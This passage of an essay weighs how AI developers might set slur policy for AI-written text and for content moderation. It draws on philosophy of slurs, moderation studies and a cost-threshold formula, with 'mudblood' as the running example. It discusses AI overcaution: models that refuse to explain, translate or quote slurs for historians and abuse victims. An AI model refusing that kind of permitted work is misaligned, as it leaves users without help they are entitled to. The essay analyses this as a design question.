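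### Deriving the rule from the best theory

A developer who wants one policy for all six cases can't yet get it by applying the true theory of slurs, because philosophers still disagree about which theory that is. In a 2025 issue of the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy*, Jeshion defends an account based on contempt and Antony defends one based on the word itself, both against Stojnić and Lepore's book.

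Even a settled theory might not produce a rule for when to use slurs. Zeman (2025), in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, surveys what philosophers recommend and finds that it doesn't neatly match their explanations of slurs' effects. Rappaport, who traces the effect of a quoted slur to how the brain processes its sound, advises against quoting slurs. Cassie Herbert relies on experiments in which merely seeing a slur affected people, but she urges only caution and suggests ways to limit the damage. Rappaport also thinks that using a reclaimed slur can be justified even if it remains toxic. Rappaport's theory explains the toxicity but not the justification, which presumably comes from what the group gains.

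Zeman also points out that uses can be combined. Suppose an AI transcribes an interview in which a muggle-born campaigner quotes another campaigner calling herself a "proud mudblood". The word is both quoted and reclaimed. Someone who is strict about quotation and lenient about reclamation needs a further principle to decide this case, and none of the philosophers in the survey has stated one.

### Weighing harms instead

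The developer could set aside the philosophical debate and ask only how each appearance of a slur affects people. Moreno and Pérez-Navarro (2021), in *Beyond the Conversation*, come close to this approach. They call a context controlled if the speaker knows the audience well enough to predict how it will take the word. They argue that a slur always derogates in an uncontrolled context, because hearers have every reason to think that the speaker looks down on the group. In a controlled context, they think a slur might not derogate.

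Moreno and Pérez-Navarro give the example of a boy called Dani, who comes home from school repeating a slur. His parents tell him never to say that word again. He doesn't know which word they mean, so they have to say it. They insult nobody, but they teach him a slur that he could use one day. Moreno and Pérez-Navarro conclude that saying a slur always has a moral downside, because it makes later uses more likely. They think saying one is sometimes justified anyway, and they reject both a total ban and any single test of which occurrences to allow.

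A chatbot is hard to classify under this scheme. It usually knows very little about the user, so the context looks uncontrolled. But the historian in case B has asked what a word means and is unlikely to take the answer as an insult. From his request, the AI can infer roughly what Dani's parents know from living with him, though the context is no longer controlled if the historian posts a screenshot.

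Zeman objects that Moreno and Pérez-Navarro don't say clearly what counts as a moral benefit, and that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an utterance. He adds that if possible later uses always matter, perhaps no context is controlled. He also doubts that it is reasonable to ask people to weigh harms and benefits when they use a slur as the ordinary name for their own group, since they do it without thinking. This last objection applies much less to a developer, who can weigh the harms and benefits in advance.

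A worse problem is that nobody can weigh harms without first deciding what counts as a harm. In Jeshion's example of the two homophobic friends, the slur upsets no one. The developer has to count it as a harm if derogating someone is bad in itself, but there may be nothing to count if only effects matter. A moderator who finds slurs in a private group of like-minded bigots faces the same choice, which theories of slurs address.

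### A different theory for each role

Another option is to choose the theory according to the AI's role. The AI would judge other people's posts by the attitude they express, but follow a ban on slurs when it speaks for itself. This makes sense because a moderator has to allow victims' reports and friendly greetings that contain slurs, which a ban would block. An AI speaking in its own voice rarely needs a slur, so a ban would rarely limit what it can usefully say, and the developer wouldn't have to settle whether a language model can feel contempt.

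The judge's half of the scheme needs information that is often missing. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review of platform policies and research on detecting abuse, finds that policies often depend on the author's intent, which software can't reliably infer from a short text. In one of its examples, the classifier ToxicBERT flags a joke about killing someone for leaving the dishes again. A current language model would almost certainly get that joke, but neither a person nor an AI can infer a motive from a text that contains no evidence of it. More context doesn't always help, because annotators may interpret it differently and agree less.

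Expressivism has a partial answer. A judge can ask what a reasonable reader would take the post to express, without considering the author's private thoughts. Some platforms already allow for this. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes TikTok's definition of hate speech, which covers content that "intends to or does attack" a group. Under this definition, the platform doesn't have to prove intent if the attack is plain.

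The carrier's role is harder to fit into a single theory. Cases B to E all involve somebody else's word or voice. If the AI counts as a speaker whenever it produces text, the ban applies to the complaint and the novelist's dinner scene, with the bad results described earlier. If it counts as a speaker only when it talks for itself, the ban covers little more than its own replies. Either way, the developer needs a separate rule for carriers, which would cover most of the difficult requests.

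### Combining the mechanisms

Jeshion explains the effects of slurs by several mechanisms at once, and a policy could likewise consider what a text claims about a group, what contempt it shows, what taboo it breaks and what associations it evokes. Such a policy suits the test cases better than any one theory. The complaint in case C derogates nobody but might still upset whoever opens it, so a developer could have the AI keep the slur and put a warning at the top.

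But a combined policy needs a way to get from its four considerations to a decision. Although an explanation can simply list four causes, a moderator has to keep the post or remove it. Without weights, anyone can use the considerations to defend what they had already decided to do.

### A threshold for removing posts

Here is one simple way, with invented numbers. A moderator isn't sure whether a post containing a slur is derogatory. Let:

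- p be the chance that it is derogatory,
- a be the cost of removing a good post,
- b be the cost of leaving a bad one.

Removing the post has an average cost of (1 − p) × a, since it might have been a good one. Leaving it up has an average cost of p × b. Removal is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to:

p > a ÷ (a + b)

If leaving a bad post does three times as much damage as removing a good one, then a = 1 and b = 3, and the moderator should remove a post when p is above 0.25.

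Now suppose that every appearance of the slur does some extra damage, c, whatever the author meant by it. Leaving the post up then costs p × b + c, and the rule becomes:

p > (a − c) ÷ (a + b)

With c = 0.6, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Suppose the moderator thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that Hermione's appeal for witnesses on Mill Lane is abuse. Her post stays up if c is zero and comes down if c is 0.6. If c equals a, the threshold is zero, and the moderator removes any post containing the slur unless certain that it is innocent. If c is larger than a, the moderator removes even posts that are certainly innocent. A ban on a word therefore makes sense as a moderation rule if one more appearance of the word is worse than deleting a good post.

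The theories have different implications for c:

- **Semantic:** On Hom and May's account, a victim's report derogates nobody, so c includes only the offence that readers take.
- **Expressivist:** A report or a fond greeting expresses no contempt, so contempt adds nothing to c. Jeshion could still add something for the broken taboo, and more for some slurs than for others.
- **Prohibitionist:** c makes up most of the harm, because good and bad posts break the same ban. It is zero for speakers whom the ban exempts.
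- **Articulation:** c depends on the spelling and the reader, and asterisks should reduce it.

Moreno and Pérez-Navarro would say that c is always above zero, even among friends, but they don't estimate it. The Italian experiments also suggest that c isn't zero, since people found slurs in reported speech somewhat offensive. But nobody seems to have measured that offence on the same scale as the loss of a good post, and 0.6 may be far too high. c must also vary with the occasion, since repeating the slur to the historian does almost no harm.

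The cut-offs used in practice imply how bad each mistake is relative to the other, even if nobody chose them for that reason. In their audit, Chance and Chang used 0.5 for ShieldGemma and 0.7 for Perspective. If the scores were true probabilities and c were zero, 0.5 would mean that the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.7 would mean that removing a good post is more than twice as bad as leaving a bad one. But the scores aren't true probabilities. For reclaimed slurs, they are poor guides to what community members think, and changing the cut-off can't correct a bad estimate of p.

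### Checking, lying and scale

People who didn't write a policy also have to be able to apply it. OpenAI says that a reader should be able to apply a good rule to a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Never write 'mudblood'" passes that test easily. With "Don't express contempt for a group", readers can agree about Draco's remarks but not about every joke. "Remove the post if p is above 0.10" passes only if both readers can see where p came from.

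Users may lie about who they are or what they want. The AI usually can't check, but it can consider what a liar would gain. Someone who falsely claims to be a historian gets an explanation of a word he typed himself, while someone who falsely claims to be his victim's best friend gets help abusing that person. The business that deploys the model can also say how far to trust its users. Askell and colleagues give the example of medical questions, which a model should be more willing to answer if the business says that it works with intensive-care teams, and more cautious about if the business says to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public. A county archive and a homework app could likewise give different instructions about slurs.

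Platforms could also ask people about their purpose before they post. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* recommends such prompts because the answers provide evidence of intent and the question makes people stop and think. Someone typing "mudblood" might have to say whether he is quoting it. He could lie, but an honest victim could explain herself before the software deleted her post.

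Norms also differ between languages. Zeman explains that some of the Roma people in Romania who call themselves by a slur don't speak Romani and have had little choice of word. A filter that flagged them for stating their ethnicity would be absurd. He thinks outsiders who ask them to justify the word risk paternalism, and that other Roma may be better placed to object. Most developers are outsiders to most of the groups their rules cover, so they need to ask those groups about their norms, and ask again as the norms change.

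An AI differs from Dani's parents most clearly in scale. They said the slur once, but a popular model makes the same choice in every similar conversation. If each mention makes the word slightly more normal, the total effect could be considerable. The harm from refusals also adds up. A model that won't explain or translate slurs fails every historian who asks about one and everyone who needs a threatening message translated. Scale makes both choices matter more, but it doesn't show which is right. It also makes mistakes more uniform, because a model repeats the same errors while a thousand human editors would make different ones.

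That uniformity does not extend across companies. Chance and Chang found such large differences between moderation systems that, in their view, how a post containing a reclaimed slur is treated depends more on which vendor a platform uses than on the platform's stated policy.

### The best case for a ban

An AI can usually help without writing a slur. It can refer to "the word in your letter", leave a blank in a complaint, or give a bigoted character a different insult. Omitting a slur by mistake is easier to correct than writing one by mistake, because the user can add the word but can't unread it. A ban on writing slurs is also easy to check, and users can't get around it by inventing a story. It applies to everyone equally, so a gay man doesn't have to tell a chatbot his sexuality to find out how it will treat his draft.

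Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer judgement to rules, list three situations in which clear rules make most sense: when mistakes have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, and when the lack of firm rules would give people an incentive to manipulate. A single misplaced slur is rarely catastrophic, so the first reason is weak here. The other two are stronger, because recognising reclaimed slurs is still difficult and some users will try to trick a model into writing abuse.

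All of this supports banning slurs in what the AI writes much better than it supports banning them in what the AI lets other people post. If the AI leaves a slur out of Hermione's complaint, she can add it herself, but she can't do that with a translation from a language she doesn't read, and she can't restore a post that a moderator has deleted. Banning words also wouldn't stop the joke about her teeth.

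### The best case for judgement in context

Moreno and Pérez-Navarro may have the best argument against any fixed rule about wording. They compare sentences that use a slur with sentences that mention one, and find derogatory and harmless examples of both. "If there are mudbloods in the building, Draco will leave" and "Institutions that treat muggle-borns as mudbloods are depraved" both use the word, but only the first sounds like an insult to muggle-borns. They argue that the difference comes from the context in which we imagine someone saying each sentence. If they are right, a rule based only on a sentence's form will always get some cases wrong, however many exceptions it includes.

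The people a ban fails are also often the ones it is meant to protect, such as the user in case C, who is complaining about abuse, and the user in case E, who is writing about his friends. Askell and colleagues count it as a failure when a model mistakes a request for a harmful one because of "superficial features", and the spelling of a word is a very superficial feature. A model that uses judgement can ask the historian which letter he means, or keep the slur in the evidence and leave it out of the covering note.

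Relying on judgement means that two similar requests may get different answers. OpenAI argues that published rules are still needed as models become more capable, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. Such rules can be taught through examples instead of a list of forbidden words, so a developer who relies on judgement could publish sample replies, as OpenAI does, for requests that involve slurs. The complaint that quotes an abusive message and the "short story" that insults a real classmate would be useful to include together, since both could contain the same sentence.
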